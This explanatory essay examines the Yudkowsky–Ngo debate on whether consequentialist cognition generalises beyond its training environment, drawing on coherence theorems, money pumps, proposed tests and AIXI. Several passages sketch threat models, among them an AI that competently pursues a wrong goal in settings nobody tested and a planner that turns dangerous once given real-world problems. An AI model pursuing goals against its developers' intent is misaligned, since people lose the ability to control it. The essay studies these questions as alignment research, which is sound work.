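# Does consequentialist cognition generalise to environments it was not shaped in?

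## What did Yudkowsky and Ngo disagree about?

Consequentialist cognition means choosing actions because of their predicted outcomes. Someone can reason this way while rejecting consequentialism as a moral theory. People do it in laboratories, airports and courtrooms, none of which existed while the human brain evolved, and it mostly works there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo disagree about why. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Ngo is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. They debated in writing over several days in September 2021, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating, and the logs later became public.

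In the most relevant exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, a few lines logged on 14 September, Ngo wrote that evolution had optimised humans' consequentialist structure for a different environment. To the extent that people are still consequentialists in a new environment, he said, this is only because they can reflect on that structure or because the two environments are strongly similar. Yudkowsky answered "False." He said the structure carried over because the coherence underneath the behaviour was simple, and a very simple pattern can generalise across weak similarities. Coherence here means that an agent's choices pursue one consistent set of preferences, so they do not defeat each other. Although the brain is large, Yudkowsky thought the idea that explains why it works is much smaller.

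Readers can easily overstate how much weight Yudkowsky puts on the simplicity of coherence, a point he made in reply to Ngo one afternoon. In a note at the start of the first log, by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he asked readers not to summarise him as having a "main" argument, because what he ends up explaining depends on where the other person is stuck.

### The terms

*Consequentialist cognition*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, gives a definition that suits both sides: an agent does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y, and it prefers Y. For example, you go to the airport so that you will later be in Oxford, not because you like airports. The agent doesn't have to put its forecast or its preference into words. A chess program that searches many moves ahead meets the definition, but only within chess. Humans can follow a chain of consequences from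 one domain into another. A person can see that a good move will win a game, that winning the game will win a tournament, that the prize money will pay for a rental car, and that they can drive the car to the supermarket for milk.

Plenty of useful behaviour involves no such forecast. A stored policy is a set of learned responses that an agent produces without working out consequences at the time. A commuter who turns left at the same junction every morning is following a stored policy. If she finds the bridge on her route closed and works out another way to the office, she is planning. While the bridge stays open, an onlooker can't tell which she is doing. Arbital's examples are a rat that repeats the turns that led it to food last time and a program that plays Pong by repeating whatever won before. Both look purposeful as long as the maze or game stays the same.

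The difference shows when the environment changes. Natural selection is backward-looking in this way, since it keeps whatever led to reproduction in the past. When people began to use birth control, human DNA did not change in response. It was still the product of selection under earlier conditions, in which sex led to children far more reliably.

A situation is out of distribution for a system when it differs from the situations that shaped the system in a way that matters to the behaviour in question. A computer program is shaped by its training data, and a species by the environment it evolved in. For someone who learned to drive on dry roads, driving on black ice is out of distribution, but driving a car of another colour is not.

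Ngo's sentence also depends on the word "reflectivity", which means an agent's ability to represent its own reasoning and goals and to change them on purpose. For example, a man uses this ability when he notices that he buys too many biscuits whenever he shops hungry, and decides to eat first.

### How the talk got there

Ngo asked what a human's utility function (a numerical measure of how much an agent values different things) is a function of. Yudkowsky suggested an exercise: take an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and find a way to exploit those choices to extract money from it. Ngo proposed an agent with a high-level concept, such as honour, that leads it to turn down offers of money. Yudkowsky replied that either the concept can be seen as helping to steer towards some outcome, or honour is not the sort of thing that optimising for other outcomes would produce.

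Ngo answered that people often don't see their concepts as steering towards anything. For example, the instinct not to kill feels like a plain prohibition, even though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was describing "a defect of human reflectivity" and not a departure from consequentialist structure. On this view, an instinct can steer a person's behaviour towards an outcome without the person knowing it. He later compared this to arithmetic, where people can use 2 + 2 = 4 to get the right number of sheep without thinking about why it is true.

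Ngo then made his remark about reflection and similar environments. Part of what followed was a misunderstanding about the word "you", which he and Yudkowsky worked out some minutes later. When Yudkowsky spoke of a concept that "you" can see as helping to reach a destination, he meant an outside observer, but Ngo took "you" to be the agent that has the concept. On Ngo's reading, an agent's honour counts as consequentialist only if the agent itself sees it as a means to an end. That requires reflection from the start, so Ngo's remark follows rather naturally. On Yudkowsky's meaning, the agent doesn't need to reflect, because it is enough that an observer could describe its honour that way. The misreading may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

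Ngo also asked whether the instinct not to kill was one of the "very simple patterns" that generalise. Yudkowsky said no, and doubted that it was even common to all cultures. He recalled a figure of 40% for the share of deaths among Yanomami men that came in fights within the tribe. So he was claiming that the structure that makes people's choices coherent carries over to new surroundings, not that everything evolution put into them does.

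### What Ngo was objecting to

Yudkowsky suspected that he had already refuted Ngo in passing. He thought Ngo might have meant that an agent which didn't know what consequentialism was couldn't extend it to new cases, and that it might be enough to point out that this doesn't require reflectivity. "That wasn't my objection," Ngo replied, and said he had more specific ideas. Soares put them on the agenda for after the break, but the discussion never reached them. It moved to whether expected utility theory had made successful predictions, then to how governments would react to AI. At the end of the day, Yudkowsky still wanted a session on concrete "ways to bypass consequentialism".

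Ngo made a wider complaint about abstractions that day. He started with recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own design, use the improved design to improve it further, and so on. He thought Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too much on that one powerful idea and considered too little how messy such ideas get in the real world. AI had since become much more capable without recursive self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky might be making the same mistake about consequentialism.

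Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply to a messy world, "just with some messiness around them", and that mentioning the messiness tells you very little unless you can say the direction of its effect. Ngo thought it made the abstraction less applicable. Yudkowsky answered that his argument about self-improvement had been right about its own subject, but something on another subject had happened first. Similarly, he argued, a start-up that fails because it can't hire programmers hasn't disproved anything about how to serve a million users. Ngo countered that the argument had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that the argument was wrong once this premise was included. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and added that one should learn to state such premises explicitly.

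Given that concession, Ngo's complaint is compatible with the claim that a simple pattern can generalise widely. He questions whether this is enough to predict how actual AI systems will behave, since other things about them may matter more. A reader who accepts his complaint still doesn't know which departures from consequentialism to expect. Ngo acknowledged this, describing his position as "a broad range of possibilities in the rough direction" of Yudkowsky being wrong about consequentialism. He had said just before that he was now much less confident about how much they disagreed on AI cognition.

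Ngo later wrote in the comments under his logged discussion with Yudkowsky that expected utility is a well-defined theory in very limited artificial settings, but that outside them it may be closer to an evocative metaphor. He said that being asked how the theory is wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money flows only metaphorically. He called the comparison exaggerated, because he did think there was something very important about consequentialism as an abstraction.

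For the specific ideas one has to go back to the conversations of 5 and 8 September. There Ngo and Yudkowsky had already been over several kinds of AI that might be clever without being consequentialist through and through:

- **An AI that understands more than it pursues.** Ngo thought that a system trained mainly to predict the world could surpass humans in understanding while lacking much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well and is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common.
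- **An agent that loses the thread.** Suppose developers train an AI on experiments that last hours or days. Ngo expected that it might do these very well and still forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had called for a long memory. Yudkowsky granted that limits of this sort could reduce the danger somewhat. But he recalled a language model, Transformer-XL, that had learned on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold stretch surprising.
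- **Obedience as a goal.** Ngo saw no reason why a mind could not have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as the making of paperclips, and guessed that suitable training would make it about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that hard optimisation for one thing tends to produce things that go along with it in that context. Evolution optimised for reproduction and got creatures with many other wants.

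These are proposals about what training might produce, and neither man had experiments to test them. Eleven days after the exchange about reflection, Ngo wrote up what he called "more positive beliefs of my own" in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had met several of its grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

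### Three claims in one

The statement that consequentialist cognition generalises can mean three different things, and much of the debate slides between them.

1. **Ability:** the system can plan well in situations unlike those that shaped it.
2. **Use:** the system does plan in every context, where it might have fallen back on stored policies or fixed rules.
3. **Goal:** its plans serve one and the same goal in all those contexts.

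An AI's ability to plan can carry over to new environments even if the AI doesn't use that ability to choose its own actions and has no single goal. The clearest example is a planner, another of Ngo's ideas, which he and Yudkowsky discussed on 8 September. It receives a description of a situation and a goal, and prints a plan for getting from one to the other. If it succeeded on every situation anyone could describe, its ability to plan would have carried over as far as possible. But it wouldn't choose what to print based on the effects of printing it, or make plans about its own circumstances. It also wouldn't keep a goal, since each request brings a new one. Ngo said that such an AI does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

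Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to describe, and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he objected that training on hypothetical problems might not yield a system that cares only about hypothetical problems. He also objected that if someone entered the real world as the hypothetical, the otherwise unchanged program would become the dangerous planner again. These objections concern how close the two designs are and which one training would find, and they don't refute the distinction between them.

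Someone can also use planning throughout her work without pursuing any single goal throughout it. A barrister may plan every case with great care, each time for whichever client has hired her. She may never think about her pension, although she could plan it perfectly well.

Given this division, Yudkowsky and Ngo were not quite addressing the same question in their exchange of 14 September. Yudkowsky replied that a simple pattern *can* generalise, which is a claim about ability. Ngo's sentence was about whether people *are* consequentialists in a new environment, which could mean ability or use. The examples of honour and the instinct not to kill concern use and goals. Evidence that people follow unexamined rules in modern life therefore does not refute Yudkowsky's reply, nor does their ability to plan a moon landing establish that they plan in every situation or towards a single goal.

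This matters for AI because people rely on systems in situations the systems weren't trained in. If a system's ability, its use of that ability and a single goal all carry over, a system with the wrong goal will pursue it competently where nobody has tested it. If only the ability carries over, people might get good plans from a system that has no lasting aims of its own.

Yudkowsky does not think the three are unrelated. In his comparison with cars, a system might never drive a blue car but could very easily do so if anything directed it to. He also expects use to spread as ability grows. On 8 September, he and Ngo discussed how much people's goals, styles of reasoning, moral constraints and conformity vary across cultures. Ngo thought this variation was hard to reconcile with the idea that every human mind contains a robust general search. Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things",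 and that it would be unwise to expect AI to have the same oddities. He thought these oddities already begin to diminish as minds approach Einstein's level. He gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to develop the theory of utility functions and did not spend his whole mind on mathematics and science. Ngo argued instead that if the consequentialists we know, at about the human level, have many odd features, then AI systems at about that level may well have some too.

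## What is the simple pattern, and what does each view predict?

The simple pattern Yudkowsky describes in his discussion log with Ngo is a way of weighing plans. An agent weights each outcome by how much it wants that outcome, and each path events might take by how likely it thinks that path is. It multiplies these weights and uses the products to divide its limited resources between conflicting plans.

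Decision theorists write the pattern as expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to *o* if it takes *a*, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Σ means summing over all the possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a baker has one van and can take it to either of two markets on Saturday. The seaside market brings in £500 if the sun shines and £50 if it rains. The covered market brings in £300 in any weather. She thinks there is a 60% chance of sun. If every pound is worth the same to her, the seaside market has an expected utility of 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 50 = 320, against 300 for the covered market, so she goes to the seaside. If the chance of sun drops to 50%, the seaside market is worth only 275 and she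 should go to the covered market instead. She should also switch if the chance of sun stays at 60% but a rival stall cuts her sunny-day takings to £400, because the seaside market is then worth 260.

She can follow the pattern without doing the arithmetic. Finding the seaside less tempting when clouds gather is enough, as long as her attraction to each market rises and falls roughly as the products in that arithmetic do.

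Yudkowsky thinks minds have a sense of likelihood because they need to divide resources. A household buys a smoke alarm and doesn't build a meteorite shelter, although a meteorite would do more damage than a fire. Without some sense of how likely each is, the household couldn't decide how much to spend preparing for either, and others could exploit its choices to take its money.

The rule fits on one line, but the baker can't use it without beliefs and aims, which it doesn't supply. Her knowledge of weather, roads and customers alone would fill a book. When Yudkowsky calls the coherence in the human brain simple, he means the rule, which a person with quite different beliefs and aims could also use.

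### The money pump

The usual argument that an agent's choices should fit the formula is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time and that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose a collector with £100 prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay £1 for the swap. He starts with C. A dealer offers him B for C and £1, then A for B and £1, then C for A and £1. He accepts all three trades, which leaves him with C again and £97, and after 33 such rounds he has only £1 left.

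No utility function can describe this collector's preferences, because it would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which makes U(A) greater than itself. The money pump shows that someone with circular preferences who also wants to keep his money can lose it and get nothing in return.

But the argument makes several assumptions. Someone must offer the trades, or they must arise by chance. The collector must not look ahead, because if he foresaw the third trade, he could refuse the first. Getting painting A must also count as the same outcome for him each time. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) uses this example to show that an agent may care about a whole sequence of events. The collector's trades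 also involve no risk, so it takes further arguments of the same kind to show that he should weight outcomes by their probabilities.

The pump also doesn't show that coherent preferences in one area will generalise to another. A collector who notices his losses and puts his paintings in a fixed order of preference may still have circular preferences over wine. The pump gives him a reason to fix those too, but no reason to expect that ordering the paintings has already fixed them. That expectation depends on Yudkowsky's further claim that the structure is simple enough to carry over.

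Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example of a loss that occurs without a dealer exploiting anyone. A hospital administrator cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose he spends £1 million on a machine that saves one life and turns down equipment that would have saved ten for the same price. By his own standards, he has lost nine lives. To avoid such losses, he has to put the same price on a life across the whole hospital, even if he never writes it down.

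### The objections

The example assumes that the administrator has a goal, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objects that the theorems can't justify this assumption. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else it might have done. By this measure, the robot is a perfect maximiser of expected utility, though nobody would say it has a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows Shah in arguing that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

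Shah agrees that AI systems will reason about consequences, but he denies that one can prove this from the mathematics of coherence. In a November 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he agreed emphatically that plans with a high impact on the world require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will end up building AI that makes such plans.

Yudkowsky partly allows for the objection in his essay. If someone values the feeling of certainty she has while deciding, choices that look inconsistent may be consistent. He accepts that this is mathematically proper and asks only whether the feeling is worth more to her than what she is deciding about, which might be other people's lives.

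A defender of the money pump can also find the missing premise in how people train AI. If developers reward a system for the money it has at the end of a task, strategies that go in circles score badly and training removes them. It would also remove a preference for going in circles. This seems a good reply for systems trained on results. But the system then cares about outcomes because of its training, which leaves open how far the effect extends beyond the tasks the developers graded.

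Grace answers Shah differently. His argument concerns what is logically possible, but she thinks what matters is how likely each behaviour is. Coherence could make some behaviours much more common without ruling any out. She also distinguishes an agent's outward behaviour from what goes on inside it. In her example, a shopping assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than she had at $5. Perhaps the assistant likes that exact sequence of purchases. But if it prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it and its makers both have a reason to change it.

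According to Grace, this pressure could work through the agent reforming itself, its makers designing or selecting for coherence, or coherent agents doing better in competition. She guesses that a reformed agent would usually want much the same things as before, but with less conflict between them, so it would push harder in one direction.

She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still fail the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people favour certainty in a way that no fixed set of utilities can explain. A system that has tendencies to act but nothing like preferences may not be under this pressure at all, although its makers might be.

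Elliott Thornley's objection is to the theorems themselves. Writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he looked up the results that people in AI safety cite. They cite them for the claim that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pick a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. He found no theorem that says so. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

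- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. The collector breaks this one.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's preferences, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble on them is worse.

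Philosophers have tried to defend the axioms with money pumps, which are arguments that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited. Thornley thinks an agent can violate Completeness without being exploitable in this way. For example, a woman might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. Many people would still be unable to choose, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

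A dealer might try to profit from the gap. The woman has the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. Then he offers her the egg alone for the album. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She gave up the egg plus a dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for Completeness and never makes her act against a preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the later ones. The best existing money pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they also fail without it.

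A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley would need a more compelling case against Completeness and against other ways of reaching the same conclusion. Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids defeating itself in one sense is coherent in a corresponding sense, so part of the disagreement is about the title.

The preferential gap is a problem for the formula, but it only slightly weakens Yudkowsky's claim about generalisation. The woman with the album still looks ahead with some care and chooses by predicted outcomes, so she is a consequentialist in the sense used here, even though no utility function describes her preferences.

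The philosopher Adam Bales has wider doubts. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, Bales denies three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that people could predict how an agent that maximised it would behave. Each claim might fail. A system may keep a small flaw because removing it isn't worth the effort. Someone who would pay a penny to escape any risk of a certain horror, however tiny, breaks the Continuity axiom but doesn't take a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a little more safety. And people can't predict much from knowing that an agent maximises something until they know what it maximises.

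The formula is still a fair idealisation of an agent that cares about outcomes and weighs them consistently. The theorems don't establish that training will produce such an agent, let alone that it will remain one in a new environment, so both have to be checked by observation.

### The quarrel over predictions

Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important observational evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because "protein blobs" trained to run around the savanna had also gone to the moon. Ngo said he wanted successful predictions that someone had made with the theory. He granted that most of a powerful theory's predictions won't be new. But evolutionary theory had led to some new ones, and he expected the same of a theory as powerful as this one was supposed to be.

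Yudkowsky replied that people had already made expected utility theory's deep predictions, on shallower grounds. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms. A sceptic calls that common sense, without considering that organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act on both.

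He gave two more examples. The first was a forecast that if people train a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes and paths and use the products to choose between plans, "by default, usually, roughly". The second was that if somebody wants money and a new regulation stops him making it, he will look for a way to make money that gets round the regulation. Ngo found it very strange that a theory with such strong claims about things nobody could yet verify should not help people understand anything they could verify.

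Ngo worried about hindsight, because people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thought falsifiable predictions were roughly the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone has already seen what they did. He thought we have to reason from them anyway, like someone lost in a forest trying to work out which way is north, though he agreed that such a person shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that the theory hadn't successfully predicted anything about either.

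They also disagreed about what kind of theory it was. Ngo thought that probability theory had made novel predictions, and cited most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to form a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him.

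In a later exchange, reprinted in the log by Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky wrote that one can fairly ask a theory of gravity for a bold prediction, such as the existence of Neptune. He considered probability theory a different kind of idea, closer to arithmetic, for which the right question is how anyone knows that the case in hand is close to the abstraction. Ngo still suspected that the abstraction might be no more than a metaphor outside a few special cases. He wanted new predictions because asking for them, like asking people to bet, separates real predictions from explanations made up afterwards.

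Yudkowsky's question is the right one for an idea this simple, but Ngo is right about what it takes to answer it. The example of the regulation doesn't help to decide between them. The man who looks for a loophole has time to think and has probably dealt with rules before. Ngo's position allows for both reflection and strong similarity, so he would predict the loophole as well. Firms in a market might even exploit the loophole without planning to, if the only ones that survived were those that happened to do something the rule didn't cover. The example does count against the idea that people merely repeat what used to work, which Ngo never held. The moon landing has the same weakness as an example, since the engineers spent years reflecting on what they were doing.

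The forecast about neural networks comes closer to a real test. If a network solved many novel problems and showed no sign of weighing outcomes by their likelihood, that would count against Yudkowsky's view, while Ngo could easily accept it. But the words "by default, usually, roughly" allow many exceptions. And because Shah is right that any behaviour fits some utility function, an observer can always find one afterwards. A test therefore requires someone to write down the outcomes and their weights first, then check whether the network's choices in a new setting fit them.

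### Five tests

A test is useful if the two views predict different results. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo proposed the five tests in the table. The predictions under Ngo's name follow from his remark about reflection and similar environments, and he might well qualify them.

| Test | If Yudkowsky is right | If Ngo is right | Chief confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A new obstacle** blocks the usual route to an outcome | The agent finds another route, even if the obstacle only weakly resembles earlier ones | It finds one if the obstacle is familiar in kind or if it can reflect; otherwise it repeats itself or flounders | The agent may have a stored response to obstacles in general, or may have met this one in training |
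| **A changed value** makes the outcome worth more or less | The agent changes its choice as soon as it learns of the change, without fresh practice | In a strange setting, old habits persist until the agent reflects on them | The agent may not have understood the change, or may have come to like the action itself |
| **Deliberation** is possible in one trial and impossible in another | Plans may get shorter, but choices still follow predicted outcomes | In new settings, planning largely breaks down when the agent can't reflect | Preventing reflection usually prevents ordinary planning too |
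| **One shared mechanism** may serve unrelated domains | A change to the mechanism alters planning in all of them | Different domains rely on different mechanisms, except where they are alike or reflection links them | The shared part may serve memory, attention or language |
| **Coherence across contexts** may rise with capability | Choices in unrelated contexts fit one set of weights better and better | Capability rises while the oddities and conflicts between contexts remain | More capable systems may recognise the test, or may have had training in sounding consistent |

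The commuter who found her bridge closed faced an obstacle, but she still wanted to reach the office. The baker faces a change of value if the seaside market starts paying her in vouchers she can't spend, because the road is open but she has no reason to take it. If she weighs outcomes, she stops going when she hears the news, whereas if she acts from habit, she drives there at least once more. This test only works if she hears about the vouchers at home, because one wasted trip might be enough to change a habit.

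A new obstacle mostly tests whether an agent can plan. A changed value better shows whether the agent uses that ability, since someone may be able to work out that a trip is pointless and still take it.

Ngo's statement names reflection, and Yudkowsky denies that reflection is necessary. Limiting the time for deliberation doesn't cleanly test this disagreement, because people can deliberate without reflecting. The baker can study a map for ten minutes without thinking about her own reasoning or what she wants from life. If an experimenter gives her only ten seconds, she loses the time to compare routes as well as the time to reflect, and a bad choice might come from either loss. A fairer experiment would give her the full ten minutes but stop her from thinking about her own thinking, which is much harder to arrange.

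Finding a shared mechanism would count against Ngo's view more than failing to find one would count against Yudkowsky's. If a small change inside a system altered how it weighed outcomes in chess, cookery and contract law alike, that would be hard to explain on Ngo's view. Yudkowsky's view could still be right if researchers found no such mechanism, because he said that the structure is simple, and a brain or a network could contain many copies of a simple structure, such as a separate one for each domain.

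Coherence across contexts bears most directly on whether one goal carries over, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models. Shah expects the shallow rules of thumb in AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amount to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist planning. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper break between the two. A gradual rise in coherence would therefore fit Shah's view better than Yudkowsky's, even if both expect the same end result.

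All five tests depend on how different the new situation is from the old one, and it is easy to judge this to fit the result without meaning to. Ngo's side can explain a success by saying the situations were strongly similar after all, and Yudkowsky's side can explain a failure by saying they weren't even weakly similar. Experimenters have to judge how similar the situations are before they see the result, for example by checking whether the habits that worked in the old situation would still work in the new one.

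## Why would a simple pattern carry over to very different environments?

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is also a claim about what training finds. In a conversation with Ngo on 5 September 2021, he said that the patterns for driving red cars would be very close to the patterns for driving blue ones, whichever plausible method of optimisation found them. He named gradient descent and genetic algorithms as two such methods. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small changes that tend to reduce the network's errors. Genetic algorithms imitate natural selection.

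Yudkowsky applied the same idea to evolution. Our ancestors had more children because they were good at chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other, and the genes that helped with this also produced people who could build nuclear power stations, even though running power stations had played no part in our ancestors' having more children. He had made a similar argument to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need training in many separate domains. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" comparable to their visual cortex.

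The comparison with red and blue cars is more persuasive than it should be, because a car's colour doesn't affect how it steers. If every road used in training had white lines along its edges, the system might learn to stay between them. It would then drive a blue car as well as a red one, but run off the first road that had no lines. So whether an ability carries over depends on which pattern the system learned. Yudkowsky expects it to learn the general pattern because that pattern is simple. We can check this reasoning with arithmetic by using description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a pattern.

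### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal square on a 10 by 10 grid with walls on some squares. It can move up, down, left or right. One way to control it is a table that gives the best move from every square. It takes two bits to pick one of four moves, so the table takes 200 bits. But if someone moves the goal or rearranges the walls, the robot needs another table.

The other way is a search program, which reads the map and the goal, works out where different sequences of moves would lead, and picks the shortest one that reaches the goal. Say this program takes 2,000 bits. For a single pair of map and goal, the table is ten times shorter. For ten pairs, the tables and the program are the same length, and for more than ten, the program is shorter. If any of the 100 squares on a map might be the goal, the tables for that one map take 20,000 bits.

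The old tables are useless on a new map, but the search program still works. If each square can be open or a wall, there are 2^100 possible maps, or about 10^30, and the same 2,000-bit program works on all of them.

If the new map's walls and goal are unrelated to those of the old maps, an old table will give the right move on roughly a quarter of the squares, about as often as guessing would. The search program will still work as long as the map is accurate, the moves have their usual effects and the goal is within reach. A simple pattern can therefore generalise between environments that share only these weak similarities, as Yudkowsky said it could.

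Searching for a route takes more computation than looking up each move in a table. With four choices at each step, a naive search that looks 20 moves ahead has to check 4^20 paths, or about 10^12. At a billion paths a second, the robot would wait 18 minutes before setting off, while with a table it could leave at once. A better program records the squares it has already reached and never examines one twice, so it needs only a few hundred checks. This works because the grid has only 100 squares, whereas chess has far too many positions to record this way.

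An animal that has to jump before a snake strikes is better off with a stored policy, even if the policy takes more bits than a planner would.

### Why a learner might favour short programs

A short program has an advantage only if the learner prefers short programs. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours them. A prior is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees any data. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, and a program of *n* bits gets the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.

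With eleven pairs of map and goal, the tables take 2,200 bits and the search program takes 2,000. Both fit the data perfectly, but the search program has 2^200 times the weight, or about 10^60. With nine pairs, the tables take 1,800 bits and outweigh the search program by the same factor. So a learner with this prior would switch abruptly from memorising to searching as the number of pairs grows.

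The prior is also very good at prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a learner uses it to predict a sequence of zeros and ones generated by a program, the total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed number of bits, enough for a program that translates one language into the other.

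### A general planner in one line

The search program works only on grids. To show that a much more general planner also has a short description, one can point to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each round AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. If it lives for *m* rounds and counts them all equally, it chooses its action at time *t* like this:

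aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ(p) 2^(−|p|)

Each operator ranges over the letter in brackets after it. The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *p* is a program that might be generating AIXI's environment. The last sum includes every program that would output the percepts e₁ to eₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ, and uses Solomonoff's method to weight each by its length |p|. The brackets before it add up the rewards still to come. The alternating max and sum operators further left mean that, in each future round, AIXI would take the best action available and average over what it might then perceive. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest expected reward.

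This is the expected-utility formula again, with rewards as the utilities and with probabilities based on the lengths of programs. It contains nothing specific to grids, markets or any other environment. The equation is complete except for a definition of the computer that runs the programs, which can also be short. So a general chooser of outcomes can have a very short description.

Nobody can build an agent from the AIXI equation, because AIXI is not computable. The equation's last sum runs over infinitely many programs, including some that never produce the next percept, and no general method can identify all of those. A sceptic can fairly reply that the equation is short because it leaves out everything that makes planning feasible. Real planners need shortcuts, which take extra bits to specify and may only work in the environments they were made for.

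### What the limiting theorems do to the argument

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible truths. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for 64 of them. Then 2^64 functions fit those answers, and for any unseen input, half of them give 0 and half give 1. If all of them are equally likely, the learner can do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. A preference for simple functions helps only if the truth tends to be simple in the same sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) says that such a preference is likely to make learning worse on more random data.

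The robot's search program would be just as short but useless in a world where "left" did something different on every square, following no rule. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on new environments keeping the regularities that the simple pattern relies on. Flint and uranium differ in almost everything that matters to a toolmaker, but people can learn how each behaves and then rely on it. Ngo could call this a strong similarity, in which case much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky would be about how to measure similarity.

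Leike and Hutter found a different weakness. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference to prediction, but they showed that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI. In one proof, they take any fixed behaviour that a computer could carry out and construct a language in which one particular world has a very short program. That world looks normal as long as the agent keeps to the fixed behaviour, but if the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero for ever. They call the resulting prior dogmatic, because AIXI keeps to the fixed behaviour, however arbitrary, to avoid the risk of zero reward.

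To see why AIXI never escapes, suppose it starts out believing that the threatening world is ten times as likely as all the alternatives together. As long as it obeys, the threatening world produces exactly the percepts it would expect anyway, so experience never changes these odds. If it disobeyed, it would have a 10 in 11 chance of getting nothing. The highest possible reward is 1, so disobedience would be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore obeys whenever it expects more than 0.1 from obedience. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, it can go on predicting only a third of the bits correctly forever, although it would get half of them right by tossing a coin.

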